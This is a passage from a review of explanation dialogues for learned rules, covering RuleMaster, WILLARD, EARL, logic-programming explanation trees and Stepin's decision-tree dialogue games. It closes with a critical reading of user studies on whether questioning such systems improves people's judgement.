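They could also retrain the system several times and tell users which conditions recur. CDH1 was the most common gene in REM's rules across the five rounds. Nearly 80 per cent of the lobular rules that included it required low activity, and all the ductal rules that included it required high activity. Earlier research also found low CDH1 activity in lobular tumours. A doctor can check that pattern against other studies, but Shams and colleagues concede that the exact thresholds may have no clear biological meaning.

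Such a count should weight each round equally. In the ductal and lobular task, the three largest rule sets contain 532 of the 556 rules, so a gene could be among the most common overall without appearing in either of the other two sets.

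## Working systems that answer questions about learned rules

Developers have built explanation facilities for learned rules since the 1980s, starting with chess rules in Edinburgh. The main examples use the induced rules to make decisions, so there is no doubt about whether the rules match the system's behavior, as there is with rules extracted from a neural network. Each system still needed something the learning algorithm had not produced, such as names for intermediate concepts, general knowledge of the subject or words for ranges of numbers.

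### Phrases written for each rule

In 1986, Shapiro and Michie published a "self-commenting facility" for chess rules learned by structured induction, which produces one decision tree for each sub-problem named by an expert. Bratko and Michie cited it to show that a system with learned rules can explain its reasoning while it runs. They also mentioned a commercial program, ExTran 7, that did the same.

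Stephen Muggleton, also working in Edinburgh, used the design in a general tool for building expert systems, which he describes in *Inductive Acquisition of Expert Knowledge* (1986). The tool's commercial version was called RuleMaster. The developer enters example decisions for each sub-problem, and the program builds a decision tree from them. The tree becomes part of a module, for which the developer also writes a short phrase, such as "decide whether to use an umbrella" for a module about the weather. Phrases can contain slots, which the system fills with the current values. Developers can also mark a module as silent to keep its inner workings out of explanations.

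RuleMaster records its reasoning as a proof tree. To explain a conclusion, it places the developer's phrases in standard sentence frames with words such as "since", "when" and "it follows that". It starts with the facts and works up to the conclusion, an order that Muggleton considered close to the way people explain logical proofs. The learned tree determines which values appear together in a sentence, and the developer supplies the wording for them. Developers can therefore keep their phrases when they retrain a tree, if the new tree uses the same attributes.

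Users can ask for an explanation whenever the system asks a question or gives advice. They can also interrupt it to find out what it is doing, or request a full report at the end. Shapiro and Michie's facility could leave out irrelevant conditions, an option they considered important. Instead of including this option, Muggleton presented the explanation one rule at a time, with more detail on request. This keeps each answer short but doesn't remove irrelevant conditions, such as the temperature in Rule C (no contact and a temperature above 37.5 predict a negative test).

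### An explanation of a storm forecast

Steve Zubrick, a meteorologist at Radian Corporation, used RuleMaster to write WILLARD, which forecasts severe thunderstorms in the central United States. A thunderstorm counts as severe if it brings a tornado, gusts above 50 knots or hailstones larger than three quarters of an inch. WILLARD has 30 modules in a hierarchy about four levels deep, and an algorithm learned all their rules from about 140 examples in total.

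Muggleton reproduces WILLARD's explanation of one forecast. With the conclusion at the top and the wording shortened, it forms this proof tree:

```
moderate chance that storms in 12 hours will be severe
 ├── upper-level destabilisation potential: sufficient
 │    └── cold air arriving at upper levels
 ├── low-level destabilisation potential: favourable
 │    ├── daytime heating: strong
 │    └── stability indices: favourable
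 │         ├── K Index: strong
 │         └── Lifted Index: strong
 ├── vertical velocity field: favourable
 │    └── approaching short-wave trough
 └── low-level moisture field: marginal
      ├── dew point at the 850-millibar level: high
      └── dew point at the surface: moderate
```

Six learned rules contributed to this forecast. They provide several steps that a dialogue can explain separately, unlike the flat rules read off a single decision tree. For example, a forecaster who accepts that the air is unstable can ask only about the moisture and receive the two dew points.

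The algorithm learned which readings make the moisture "marginal", but a person chose to include a concept called "low-level moisture field". Zubrick wrote the system, so the wording is presumably his. The wording suits other forecasters, who know what a short-wave trough is.

The explanation doesn't show why a high dew point at one level and a moderate one at the surface make the moisture only marginal. The forecaster would need the examples behind the rule to see that. There can't be many, since the 30 modules have 140 examples in total, fewer than five each on average. Zubrick provided the first examples himself and later added cases from real weather data. He could be asked about his own examples, but a case from the data shows only what happened on one occasion.

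The explanation also omits WILLARD's record on new cases. Muggleton gives results for eight days in 1984 when WILLARD and US National Weather Service forecasters covered the same storms. WILLARD detected a smaller share of the severe storms than the forecasters did on seven of those days, but it had a lower false alarm rate on six. A forecaster who knew this would be more cautious when WILLARD predicted no severe weather, even if its reasons looked sensible.

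### Concepts that an expert names afterwards

Muggleton said that building expert systems had a new bottleneck, the expert's work of dividing up the problem, and he was developing a program called Duce to ease it. Duce rewrites a set of rules in a more compact form by introducing new concepts. For each concept it proposes, it shows an expert several examples and asks whether the concept makes sense and what to call it.

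Muggleton tested Duce on Shapiro's harder chess endgame. The program displayed its examples as positions on a chessboard, so the expert, chess endgame specialist Ivan Bratko, didn't have to read a long list of conditions. Bratko accepted two of the concepts Duce proposed and named them "delayed queening" and "mate threat". The experiments were still in progress at the time.

A dialogue could use such names instead of labels like the conversational assistant's "pred3". But the names are only as accurate as the expert's guess about what the examples have in common. If Duce's concept also covered positions without a mate threat, an explanation using the name would be wrong for those positions, even if the rule gave the right result.

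### Right answers for different reasons

RuleMaster's explanations also helped developers find mistakes that accuracy tests had missed. Charles Riese used the tool to build EARL, which diagnoses faults in large electrical transformers from the gases dissolved in their oil. In all 859 test cases, EARL and a human expert agreed about whether there was a problem. Both found a problem in 208 cases and none in 651.

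The developers found that EARL's explanation differed from the expert's in four of the 208 problem cases. Muggleton reports this as 0.5 per cent of all cases tested, but it is 1.9 per cent of the cases with a fault to explain. He warns that reasoning which happens to produce the right answer once could later produce a wrong and costly one.

In the four cases that Muggleton describes as correct conclusions reached "for the wrong reasons", the evidence shows only that EARL's reasons differed from the expert's. Engineers opened ten transformers to look for the actual fault, all from the 204 cases in which the explanations matched, and the joint diagnosis was correct every time. Nobody seems to have opened the transformers in the four disputed cases.

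EARL is good evidence that an explanation can help someone who knows the subject spot a doubtful learned rule. The expert could compare EARL's explanation of every fault with his own, whereas a transformer's owner would have seen only the correct diagnosis and a plausible reason.

RuleMaster's method worked for conclusions about a single situation. Muggleton also had a program learn sequences of moves for another chess endgame, but he had not found a satisfactory way to explain the sequences. A player who asks about a move may want to know what it prepares for, and the conditions that triggered the move don't show this.

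### Learning rules from background knowledge

In inductive logic programming, an algorithm learns rules from examples and from background knowledge (facts and rules that people supply). The learned rules can describe relations between things, such as "A hunts B", as well as the properties of one thing. Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021) built an explanation dialogue on such rules in *Explanation as a process*.

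Let T be the background knowledge, E⁺ the set of positive examples and E⁻ the set of negative examples. The algorithm looks for a set of rules M that meets two conditions:

- T ∪ M ⊨ p for every p in E⁺: together with the background knowledge, the rules prove every positive example.
- T ∪ M ⊭ n for every n in E⁻: they prove none of the negative examples.

The algorithm finds one rule at a time. It searches for the best rule that proves at least one positive example and no negative ones. "Best" can mean proving the most positive examples. The algorithm then sets aside the positive examples that the rule proves and repeats the search until none remain.

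Finzel and colleagues use a small world of animals and plants. The background knowledge includes the facts that Bobby is a rabbit and that mammals are animals, and rules that pass such properties down the hierarchy. Sixteen examples state which living beings track down which others. From these, the algorithm learned two rules:

- A tracks down B if A is a carnivore and B is a herbivore.
- A tracks down B if A is a herbivore and B is a plant.

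The negative examples explain some of the conditions. If the second rule required only that B is a plant, it would also prove that clover tracks down clover, which is one of the negative examples. A system that kept the examples could use this one to explain why the rule also requires A to be a herbivore.

### An explanatory tree with three levels

When the system proves that one being tracks down another, it stores the successful steps in what Finzel and colleagues call an explanatory tree. A simplified part of the tree for the fact that Bella tracks down Bobby looks like this:

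```
Bella tracks down Bobby
 ├── Bella is a carnivore
 └── Bobby is a herbivore
      └── Bobby is a rabbit, and rabbits are herbivores
```

Users can ask for three levels of explanation. A global explanation gives the learned rules in answer to a question such as "What does 'tracks down' mean?" A local explanation applies a rule to one case, such as "Bella tracks down Bobby because Bella is a carnivore and Bobby is a herbivore." In a drill-down request, the user selects one of these reasons and asks for the reason behind it. Users can repeat this until they reach a basic fact, and can then ask for a picture, for example of a rabbit. They can also go back to the previous explanation.

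The system builds its sentences from templates and joins each statement to its reasons with "because". A general template is enough for a relation such as "is a", but other relations may need one written for the subject area. Finzel and colleagues state that the approach works for any set of rules from inductive logic programming, provided templates can put the rules into words. Almost any set meets this condition technically, but a template can't make up for a relation that has no meaningful name, and could produce a sentence such as "A pred3 B" that the user couldn't understand.

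Most of the drill-down in this example comes from knowledge that people supplied. The step from "tracks down" to "carnivore" and "herbivore" uses a learned rule, whereas the step from "herbivore" to "rabbit" uses the researchers' facts about animals. A user who doubts that rabbits are herbivores can look it up, but one who doubts that carnivores track down herbivores can only examine the sixteen examples, which are a much weaker basis. The dialogue uses "because" for both steps, so users can't tell which one was learned. Developers could fix this by labelling each step as learned or supplied.

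The tree also covers only positive cases. If the system can't prove that Bobby tracks down Bella, there is no proof to turn into a tree, so this method can't answer a user who asks "why not?"

The algorithm as described also assumes that the examples contain no errors, which can be risky, as the soybean records with swapped codes for "yes" and "no" show. The rules must prove every positive example, so an incorrect one would force the algorithm to include a rule for it, and the dialogue would cite that rule like any other.

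### Six requests about a decision tree

Stepin, Catala and Alonso-Moral, in *A Proof of Concept on Dialogue Games for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, designed a dialogue that does answer "why not?" for rule-based classifiers. The longer *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* sets out the dialogue's rules in full and applies it to decision trees for identifying a beer's style, a basketball player's position and a type of thyroid disease.

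The system begins by stating its prediction. From then on, only the user makes requests and only the system answers them. There are six kinds of request:

| Request | Example | When the user can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why is this beer a Blanche? | After the prediction |
| Reason against another class | Why is it not a Porter? | After the system has responded to "why?", once for each class |
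| Definition | What do you mean by bitterness? | Once for each feature in the current explanation |
| Details | How high is "high"? | Once for each feature in the current explanation |
| Another reason | Can you explain "Blanche" differently? | While discussing the reason for the prediction |
| Another reason against a class | Can you explain "not Porter" differently? | While discussing that class, as long as the system has more answers |

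Users can end the dialogue on any of their turns by accepting or rejecting the prediction. If the system can't answer a request, it reports this and the user can make a different request. Once users ask about a different class, they can't return to the previous one. In the example, someone who has moved from Stout to Porter can no longer ask how bitter a Stout is.

One advantage of this protocol over the dialogue by Xu and colleagues is that users of learned systems can ask "why not?" without having rules of their own. They name the class they expected, and the system states what would have led to it.

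The person in record 8 had a high temperature but no contact. In the dialogue by Xu and colleagues, asking "why not positive?" never brought up the lack of contact. The system by Stepin and colleagues would compare Rule C, which predicts a negative test, with Rule B, the only rule that predicts a positive one. It would reply that the test would be positive if the temperature were above 37.5 and there had been contact. The user would then know what the prediction depended on, but not why contact should matter.

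### Finding the nearest path

Each path through a tree is a list of conditions. If several paths lead to the class the user asked about, the system chooses the one whose conditions differ least from those of the path it followed.

Suppose a beer has a colour value of 2 and a bitterness of 18. An invented tree contains these paths:

- Blanche: colour at most 3 and bitterness at most 21.
- Pilsner, first path: colour at most 3 and bitterness above 21.
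- Pilsner, second path: colour above 3 and bitterness at most 32.5.
- IPA: colour above 3 and bitterness above 32.5.

The beer follows the first path, so the tree predicts Blanche. The user asks why it is not a Pilsner. The system lists every condition in the tree and writes 1 if a path contains it and 0 if not:

| Condition | Blanche | Pilsner, first path | Pilsner, second path |
|---|---|---|---|
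| Colour at most 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour above 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bitterness at most 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bitterness above 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bitterness at most 32.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bitterness above 32.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences from Blanche | – | 2 | 4 |

The system then counts the rows in which each Pilsner path differs from the Blanche path. The researchers call this method XOR, after the exclusive-or function. The first Pilsner path has two differences and the second has four, so the system uses the first. If the user asks for another answer, it uses the second.

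When paths tie, the method selects the one with fewer features, or chooses at random if they are still equal (Stepin, 2023, *Argumentative Conversational Agents for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). Users who ask the same question twice could therefore receive different answers, both true of the tree.

The count measures how much two lists of conditions differ, not how much the beer would have to change. Both Pilsner paths require a change in only one measurement. For the first, the bitterness has to rise from 18 to above 21. For the second, the colour has to rise from 2 to above 3, and the bitterness can stay at 18 because it is already below 32.5. But the method counts the second path as twice as far away, because it treats "at most 21" and "at most 32.5" as unrelated conditions. The dialogue by Xu and colleagues has a similar weakness with rules that differ only in a threshold.

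### Turning intervals into words

The system then replaces the numbers with words. For the beer data, an expert brewer had divided each measurement into named ranges. Bitterness is low from 7 to 21, low-medium up to 32.5, medium-high up to 47.5 and high up to 250. The system compares the interval on the chosen path with these ranges and uses the name of the most similar one.

The first Pilsner path requires a bitterness above 21, which gives an interval from 21 to 250. The range called "high" covers most of that interval, so the answer becomes, "It would be Pilsner if colour were pale and bitterness were high." This is true of the tree, since a pale beer with high bitterness would follow that path. But the user would naturally conclude that the beer needs a bitterness of at least 47.5, when anything above 21 would do. The search for the nearest path was meant to find a small change, but this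 wording makes the change look large.

Users can discover this by asking for details. The system described in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* then gave both the range that the word stood for and the interval on the path. But someone who found "high bitterness" clear would have no reason to ask.

The wording of an explanation can even contradict the patient's data. In one published example, the system explained a prediction of secondary hypothyroidism partly by stating that the patient's triiodothyronine, a thyroid hormone, was "medium". The patient's value was 1.2, but in the ranges the researchers used, "low" covers 0.05 to 3.56 and "medium" starts at 3.56.

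This probably happens because the system chooses a word for the interval on the path instead of the patient's own value. If the path required a value above 1.1, for instance, the interval would overlap all three ranges, and "medium" would match it best. The sentence about the patient could then be false even if the prediction and the path were correct. A developer could prevent this by checking that each word in the answer to "why?" also fits the measured value.

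Another weakness of the thyroid words is that no doctor defined them. The researchers divided the range of each measurement into three equal parts and called them low, medium and high, so "medium" means the middle third of the range, whether or not a doctor would consider the value normal. A user would have to ask which values the word covers, and the answer would still not give their medical significance.

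Stepin also applied these methods to fuzzy rules, in which a case can meet a condition to some degree. One algorithm for learning such rules produces conditions like "Height is MF0", where MF0 is an automatically generated label for a curve, so readers especially need a translation into words. The system finds the ordinary term whose range is closest to the curve and displays "Height is short" instead. The new wording is readable, but it is only as accurate as the match between the two ranges.

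Stepin used fixed sentence templates instead of a neural text generator because he considered fidelity to the data more important than natural style. The thyroid example shows that templates alone don't guarantee fidelity, because they reproduce the chosen word even if it doesn't fit the number.

### Only one true answer to "why?"

The protocol lets users ask for another reason for the prediction, but the decision-tree system never gives one, because a case follows exactly one path through a tree. Other paths may lead to the same class, but citing one would misdescribe how the tree reached its decision. A "why not?" question, however, can have several true answers, because it concerns something that didn't happen.

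This distinction holds for a single tree but not for every set of learned rules. When rules vote, as in REM, several may contribute to the same result, and a user who asks for another reason should then receive one. Fuzzy rules can also apply together. Stepin considered combining all the active rules in one explanation but decided to cite only the strongest, for consistency with the trees. This keeps the answer short but omits part of what produced the prediction.

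Wanting to offer several answers to "why not?" also influenced the researchers' choice of learning algorithm. They compared three ways of growing decision trees and chose RandomTree, the only one that produced at least two paths to every class in all three tasks, apart from two beer styles. With the other algorithms, the system would sometimes have had no second answer to give.

More paths make the dialogue richer but leave fewer examples to support each rule. The beer tree has 28 paths for 400 beers. The thyroid tree has 457 paths for 3,772 patients, or about eight patients per path, and 220 of the paths lead to "no hypothyroid". A user who asked why a patient did not belong to that class could request another answer 219 times. The system ranks these answers by similarity to the path it followed, regardless of how many patients support each one, so an answer near the top might rest on a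 single unusual patient.

The answers to "why not?" also describe only the tree's prediction. "It would be 'no hypothyroid' if this hormone were low" means that the tree would then give a different result, not that lowering the hormone would cure the patient. Stepin left causal relations between features to future work, so the method may suggest a change in one hormone that could not occur without a change in another.

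### From running to being useful

These systems settle the first of the three questions about dialogue and learned rules, at least for induced rules, by showing that a dialogue can run on them. The dialogue can cover "why?", "why not?", definitions and numerical details, even for a tree with hundreds of paths, and it can handle rules about relations as well as rules about simple measurements.

None of these systems used rules extracted from a neural network. *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* limits direct use of its protocol to interpretable rule-based classifiers, and Finzel and colleagues mention explaining neural networks only as a future possibility. Both dialogues would probably run on extracted rules of the right form. But if the network still made the decisions, the developer would have to check each answer to "why not?" against the network.

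Experiments are needed to show whether users can judge a decision better after such a dialogue. Finzel and colleagues had not yet run a user study, while Stepin and colleagues tried their system with volunteers. The comparison between EARL and its expert examined the reasons behind individual decisions, but it involved one person, who already knew how to make those decisions.

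## Experiments with people who question rule-based systems

Researchers have let people question systems that use hand-written rules and systems that use learned decision trees. Most participants liked the conversations, and most of those who questioned a decision tree system accepted its prediction. But these experiments provide little evidence that asking questions helped participants tell right conclusions from wrong ones. Two larger experiments measured understanding and agreement more carefully, but they used random forests, which predict by a vote among many decision trees, and their dialogues explained the forests without citing the trees' rules.

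### Finding the missing fact or rule

Xu and colleagues tested their dialogue with 24 volunteers from a computer science department. They wrote six scenarios about Covid restrictions in which the system and the participant had nearly the same facts and rules. The system stated a conclusion that the participant's own information did not support, and the participant had to find out why. Each person did this in two different scenarios, once with the system's proof tree and once with the dialogue. In each scenario, four people saw the tree and four used the dialogue.

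Afterwards, participants described the difference in their own words and rated, from 0 to 4, how easy the explanation was to understand and how helpful it was.

| Scenario | Nodes in the tree | What differed | Found it with the tree | Found it with the dialogue | Ease, tree / dialogue | Helpfulness, tree / dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | System lacked a fact | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.25 / 2.5 |
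| 2 | 14 | User lacked a fact | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2.25 / 2.5 | 2 / 2 |
| 3 | 18 | User lacked a rule | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1.5 / 3 | 1.75 / 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | System lacked a rule | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 / 2.75 | 0.25 / 2.25 |
| 5 | 7 | System lacked a fact | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2.5 / 2.75 | 2.5 / 2 |
| 6 | 6 | Their rules differed | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 / 3 | 2.75 / 2.25 |

In total, 21 of 24 people found the difference with the dialogue and 15 of 24 with the tree. The whole advantage comes from scenarios 1 and 4. In both, the system's conclusion was that something could not be proved, so the tree was a single node marked "unprovable". Such a tree doesn't show which fact or rule is missing, and none of the eight people who saw one found the difference, compared with seven of the eight who used the dialogue.

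In the other four scenarios, tree users succeeded in 15 of 16 cases (94 per cent) and dialogue users in 14 of 16 (88 per cent), a difference of one person. Xu and colleagues saw little difference between the two formats in most of these scenarios. An experiment would need roughly 340 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

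The results for scenarios 1 and 4 also don't show that taking turns helped. The dialogue told people which condition failed, which the tree left out. The system works this out during the conversation, but a developer could make it print the answer straight away. When the Covid system wrongly told Harry and Sara that they could not meet, one line would have been enough: "The rule for meeting failed because there is no record that Harry is vaccinated." A fair test of turn-taking would compare the dialogue with a line like that.

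Still, 20 of the 24 participants preferred the dialogue to the tree, and 18 found it easy. The single-node trees can explain only part of this preference, because only eight participants saw one and at least 12 of the other 16 preferred the dialogue. However, each person compared a tree for one scenario with a dialogue about another, and the dialogue's scenario may have been easier. In the four scenarios whose trees had more than one node, participants on average rated the dialogue easier (2.8 against 2.3) but no more helpful (2.2 against 2.3). The gap in ease was widest for the tree with 18 nodes, which fits the idea that dialogue helps with long chains of reasoning, but only eight people worked on that scenario.

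The standard for "finding the difference" was also fairly low. The researchers accepted very short answers such as "There was a different rule", but rejected answers that added a mistake. Their example is someone in scenario 2 who noticed a missing rule but stated its conditions wrongly. This example probably belongs to scenario 3, because in scenario 2 the user lacked a fact and all eight answers counted as correct. Dialogue users had an additional hint, since the conversation ends with an announcement that a difference has been found.

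The dialogue did best when the proof was empty and the system had no rule to show. This would not happen with a decision tree, because every case follows some path to a prediction. For the person in record 8, who has a high temperature and no contact, the system predicts negative and shows Rule C. Relational rules, such as rules about which animals track down others, can still produce an empty proof when the system cannot prove that a relation holds.

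Unlike most users of learned rules, the volunteers had a list of rules to compare with the system's. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that working with these rules took a lot of mental effort, and they planned to state them more simply for people from other backgrounds.

The experiment also did not measure whether participants knew if the system or the user was right. The system lacked something in scenarios 1, 4 and 5, and the user did in scenarios 2 and 3. A participant could correctly report that the two had different rules and still believe the wrong one.

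### Sixty conversations about decision trees

Stepin and colleagues tested their dialogue on rules that an algorithm had learned. Participants chose a topic and saw the measurements of a basketball player, a beer or a thyroid patient, along with a decision tree's prediction. They knew nothing about the data behind the tree. They could question the system until they felt ready to accept or reject the prediction. The researchers collected 60 conversations, but there may have been fewer than 60 participants because each could choose more than one topic.

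The results by topic, from *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, were:

| Topic | Accuracy of the tree | Conversations | Asked for an explanation | Accepted the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball position | 54.0% | 14 | 12 | 13 (93%) |
| Beer style | 93.5% | 37 | 36 | 34 (92%) |
| Thyroid disease | 95.3% | 9 | 9 | 5 (56%) |

Participants were not more likely to accept predictions from more accurate trees. The basketball tree was right for only 27 of 50 players in testing, yet 13 of 14 people accepted its prediction. The thyroid tree was the most accurate, but participants rejected its prediction most often. Only nine conversations were about thyroid disease, so the exact rejection rate means little, but there is no sign that the dialogue helped people recognise that the basketball tree was weak.

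The study used only one case for each topic, and the prediction was correct every time, though participants did not know this. They accepted 52 of the 60 predictions, but someone who accepted everything without reading would have been right all 60 times. The experiment therefore can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of agreeing.

Suppose people accept 93 per cent of the basketball tree's correct predictions and the same share of its wrong ones. Out of 100 predictions, 46 would be wrong, and people would accept about 43 of those. Their decisions to accept or reject would be right in 0.54 × 0.93 + 0.46 × 0.07 ≈ 53 per cent of cases, slightly below the 54 per cent they would get by accepting every prediction. The study did not test whether people accept wrong predictions this readily.

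Some comments suggest that participants had little basis for judging the predictions. One, who had discussed a beer, reported having "no experience or grounds on which to doubt" the system. Another explained, "the system had the numbers, so I believed it from start to finish". A third knew nothing about basketball but accepted the prediction because the explanations were convincing. These people understood the dialogue but could not use it to find out how often the tree was wrong.

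One participant in the beer scenario wanted to know how accurate the measurements were, how probable the prediction was and how the system had calculated that probability. Another participant wanted the second most likely thyroid diagnosis. The dialogue gave them no way to ask for any of this, although the researchers had already measured each tree's accuracy. Telling a user in the basketball scenario that "this tree was right for 27 of 50 players" would have given them a better reason for caution than any of the available answers.

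Stepin and colleagues listed questions that a future version should handle. Users could ask whether the prediction is correct, how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was calculated. They could also ask what data support a word such as "high" and whether the source of a definition is credible. Most of these questions are about the evidence behind a learned rule.

### What people asked

Participants made 331 requests for explanation:

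| Request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical details of a word such as "high" | 99 | 30% |
| Why not another class? | 76 | 23% |
| Definition of a feature such as bitterness | 62 | 19% |
| Why this prediction? | 57 | 17% |
| Another answer to "why not?" | 37 | 11% |

Almost half of the requests were for details or definitions, so people often needed help with the wording before they could consider the reasoning. In the beer scenario, 31 of the 36 people who asked "why?" followed up with one of these requests before they asked their first "why not?". Some of the words that replaced numbers also needed explaining. The reason for "Blanche", for example, was partly that the beer's strength was "session", and one participant complained of having no idea what that meant. Participants could use the dialogue to get a definition of strength and the range of values, but not an explanation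 of "session".

"Why not?" questions were popular and often came near the end of the dialogue. Of the 49 people who asked for an explanation and eventually accepted the prediction, 27 did so straight after an answer to "why not?", and only one straight after the reason for the prediction. This supports letting users of learned rules ask why the system didn't predict the class they expected, although the last answer people read may not be the one that convinced them.

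Participants also asked for a different answer to "why not?" about half as often as they got an original one. Stepin and colleagues took this as evidence that the answer a system ranks as most relevant may not satisfy the user. But the menu offered alternatives, and the researchers had chosen their learning algorithm so that alternatives would usually exist, so curiosity may explain some of the requests. One participant, who had misunderstood the option, asked for an alternative after a question about Pilsner and was disappointed to get another answer about Pilsner.

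In the thyroid scenario, three of the four people who rejected the prediction did so right after an alternative answer. Their reasons are unknown, but the explanation they had received described the patient's triiodothyronine as "medium" when it was "low" by the system's own ranges. Anyone who asked for the numbers could have noticed this error. If that is why they rejected a correct diagnosis, their distrust was reasonable, but an experiment that counts acceptance as success would count it as a failure.

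The study had no group that only read the path through the tree, so it does not show whether the conversation was better than a printed rule. Its participants were also unusually well educated. Of the 52 who gave details about themselves, 20 had a doctorate and another 25 had a master's degree. People with less experience of reading technical explanations might ask different questions or give up sooner.

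### Learning to predict a model

A more direct way to measure understanding is to ask people what a model will do in new cases. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues used this method to compare a dialogue with a written report. Their model, a random forest, used attributes such as age, occupation and investment gains to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

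The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants guessed the incomes of ten people without seeing any predictions by the model. This measured their intuition.
2. They then studied ten further cases. For each one, they made a guess, saw the model's prediction and received an explanation. After that, they predicted the result for a slightly altered version of the same person.
3. Finally, they returned to the first ten people and predicted what the model would say about each.

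One group received every explanation at once in a report, while the other chose questions from a list and saw the answers in a chat window. Both groups had access to the same information, which makes this a much cleaner test of dialogue than one in which only the dialogue contains the answer.

The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed 107 of them, 53 with the dialogue and 54 with the report. The groups' intuition was similar at the start, but dialogue users were better at predicting the model at the end (p = 0.004). This p-value fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.007, so the finding holds either way. Based on the printed test statistic, a randomly chosen dialogue user has a better score than a randomly chosen report user about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 998/(53 × 54) ≈ 0.65, counting ties as half), compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

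The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, how confident they were in their final answers or how well they predicted the altered cases during the learning phase. Asking people only whether they understood would not have revealed the dialogue's benefit.

The researchers excluded 93 of the 200 recruits, which makes the result less certain. Some had not finished, had failed an attention check or had been too fast. Others had justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a random attribute that had no influence on the predictions. Excluding this second group removed inattentive participants, but it could also have removed attentive ones who had misunderstood the model. If one format produced more such misunderstandings than the other, the comparison among the remaining participants would be slightly biased.

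The best performers made particular use of the question about what would happen if one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same. In the dialogue group, people who asked more questions about individual attributes tended to get higher final scores (r = 0.51). This does not prove that the questions caused the understanding, because more motivated people may have asked more questions. Yet both the best and the worst performers rated the answers about changing one attribute as the least useful type, so users' ratings are a poor guide to which questions a dialogue should include.

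A dialogue about learned rules could easily let users ask this kind of question. For record 8, the system would change "no contact" to "contact", run the decision tree again and report that the prediction becomes positive.

Mindlin and colleagues used methods that can explain any model by observing how its predictions change, and did not show participants the rules in the forest's trees. One of these methods, Anchors, gives conditions under which a prediction will stay the same, which is close to an extracted rule for a single case. The others ranked the attributes, listed changes that would reverse the prediction, or gave statistics about the data. The result supports dialogue as a format for explaining learned models, but it does not show that people learn from a dialogue that cites learned rules one at a time.

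A preliminary study with 80 computer science students suggests that people may have difficulty with learned rules. It used a diabetes dataset in which every attribute was a number. The students struggled to remember the thresholds and apply them to new patients, partly because the thresholds changed from case to case. They also found the medical terms hard. For the main experiment, the researchers switched to the income data, in which most attributes are categories. Decision trees often produce numeric conditions such as "above 37.5", so the main experiment's positive result comes from a task that avoids one of the main obstacles to understanding learned rules.

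People who can predict a model's output may still not know whether that output is correct. Someone who has learned Rules A to C can predict that the tree will give a negative result for a person with a temperature of 38.4 and no contact, but they don't know whether that person's test will be negative. Mindlin and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between the model's correct and incorrect predictions, because they wanted to find out how well people understood what the model does.

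### Good reasons for a bad model

A learned rule usually comes without a reason to believe it, and a developer might try to supply one from outside the model. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (2025), Feustel, Schindler and colleagues tested a dialogue that does this. It explained random forests that decided on credit applications or assessed diabetes risk. It could describe the model and also offer general knowledge about the subject, such as why a person's savings matter to a lender.

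The researchers collected this knowledge from websites and from texts that language models had written and people had checked. A program arranged it into trees of arguments. Each tree starts from the claim that a feature is relevant to the outcome, and further arguments support or attack that claim. The team then corrected the trees by hand, which left 52 arguments about credit and 60 about diabetes.

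In a typical conversation, the system first tells the user which feature most influenced the prediction, then asks whether the user wants to know why that feature is relevant. If so, it randomly selects one of the arguments attached to the feature. The answer does not always fit the question. In a published example, a user asks how the duration of a loan affects the chance of approval, and the system replies that lenders may favour larger amounts for purposes such as home improvements.

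To test whether this knowledge helped people recognise a bad model, the researchers trained two versions of each forest, one on correct data and one on data with every label reversed. The reversed credit model learned to approve applicants it should have rejected, and vice versa. Each of 80 participants in the UK used only one kind of model and had two conversations, one about credit and one about diabetes. The general knowledge was available in only one of the two. The researchers expected it to increase agreement with the correct model and reduce agreement with the reversed one.

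Afterwards, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with the model's decisions. The table separates conversations in which participants received general knowledge from those in which they did not.

| | Correct model, without | Correct model, with | Reversed model, without | Reversed model, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 3.56 | 3.67 | 3.30 | 4.15 |
| Diabetes | 3.62 | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.12 |
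| Both | 3.59 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.57 |

In the credit scenario, people rated the reversed model highest when they had read the general knowledge. The increase from 3.30 to 4.15 was the opposite of what the researchers had expected, and it was the only difference in agreement that remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03). They warned that well-structured arguments may lead people to accept wrong decisions uncritically.

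This warning is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the p-value suggests. The 13 people in the 4.15 group had chosen to receive the general knowledge, while the 27 in the comparison group either had no access to it or had access but did not ask. People already inclined to agree may have been more willing to accept the offer of further reasons. The correction for multiple comparisons also covered only three at a time, although there were 12 in all, counting separate ratings of how plausible the decisions were. The result would not be significant if corrected for all 12.

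The ratings for the reversed models are worrying even if users had no general knowledge to rely on. Every label in these models' training data was wrong, yet people's average agreement with them was 3.22, close to the 3.59 for the correct models. For diabetes, the form gave normal ranges for measurements such as glucose, which users could have compared with the predictions. The dialogues let people ask which features mattered and what would change the result, but many evidently did not notice that the model had learned everything backwards.

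The form of the arguments may have contributed to this. The main claim in each tree is that a feature is relevant, not that a high value should make approval more likely. "Savings are relevant" is true both of a model that approves people for having savings and of one that rejects them for it. Similarly, a doctor would agree that asthma is relevant to a pneumonia patient's risk, but the asthma rule learned from the pneumonia data had its effect in the wrong direction. A dialogue that adds outside reasons to learned rules should therefore check that each reason supports the direction of the rule, and show the user any conflict.

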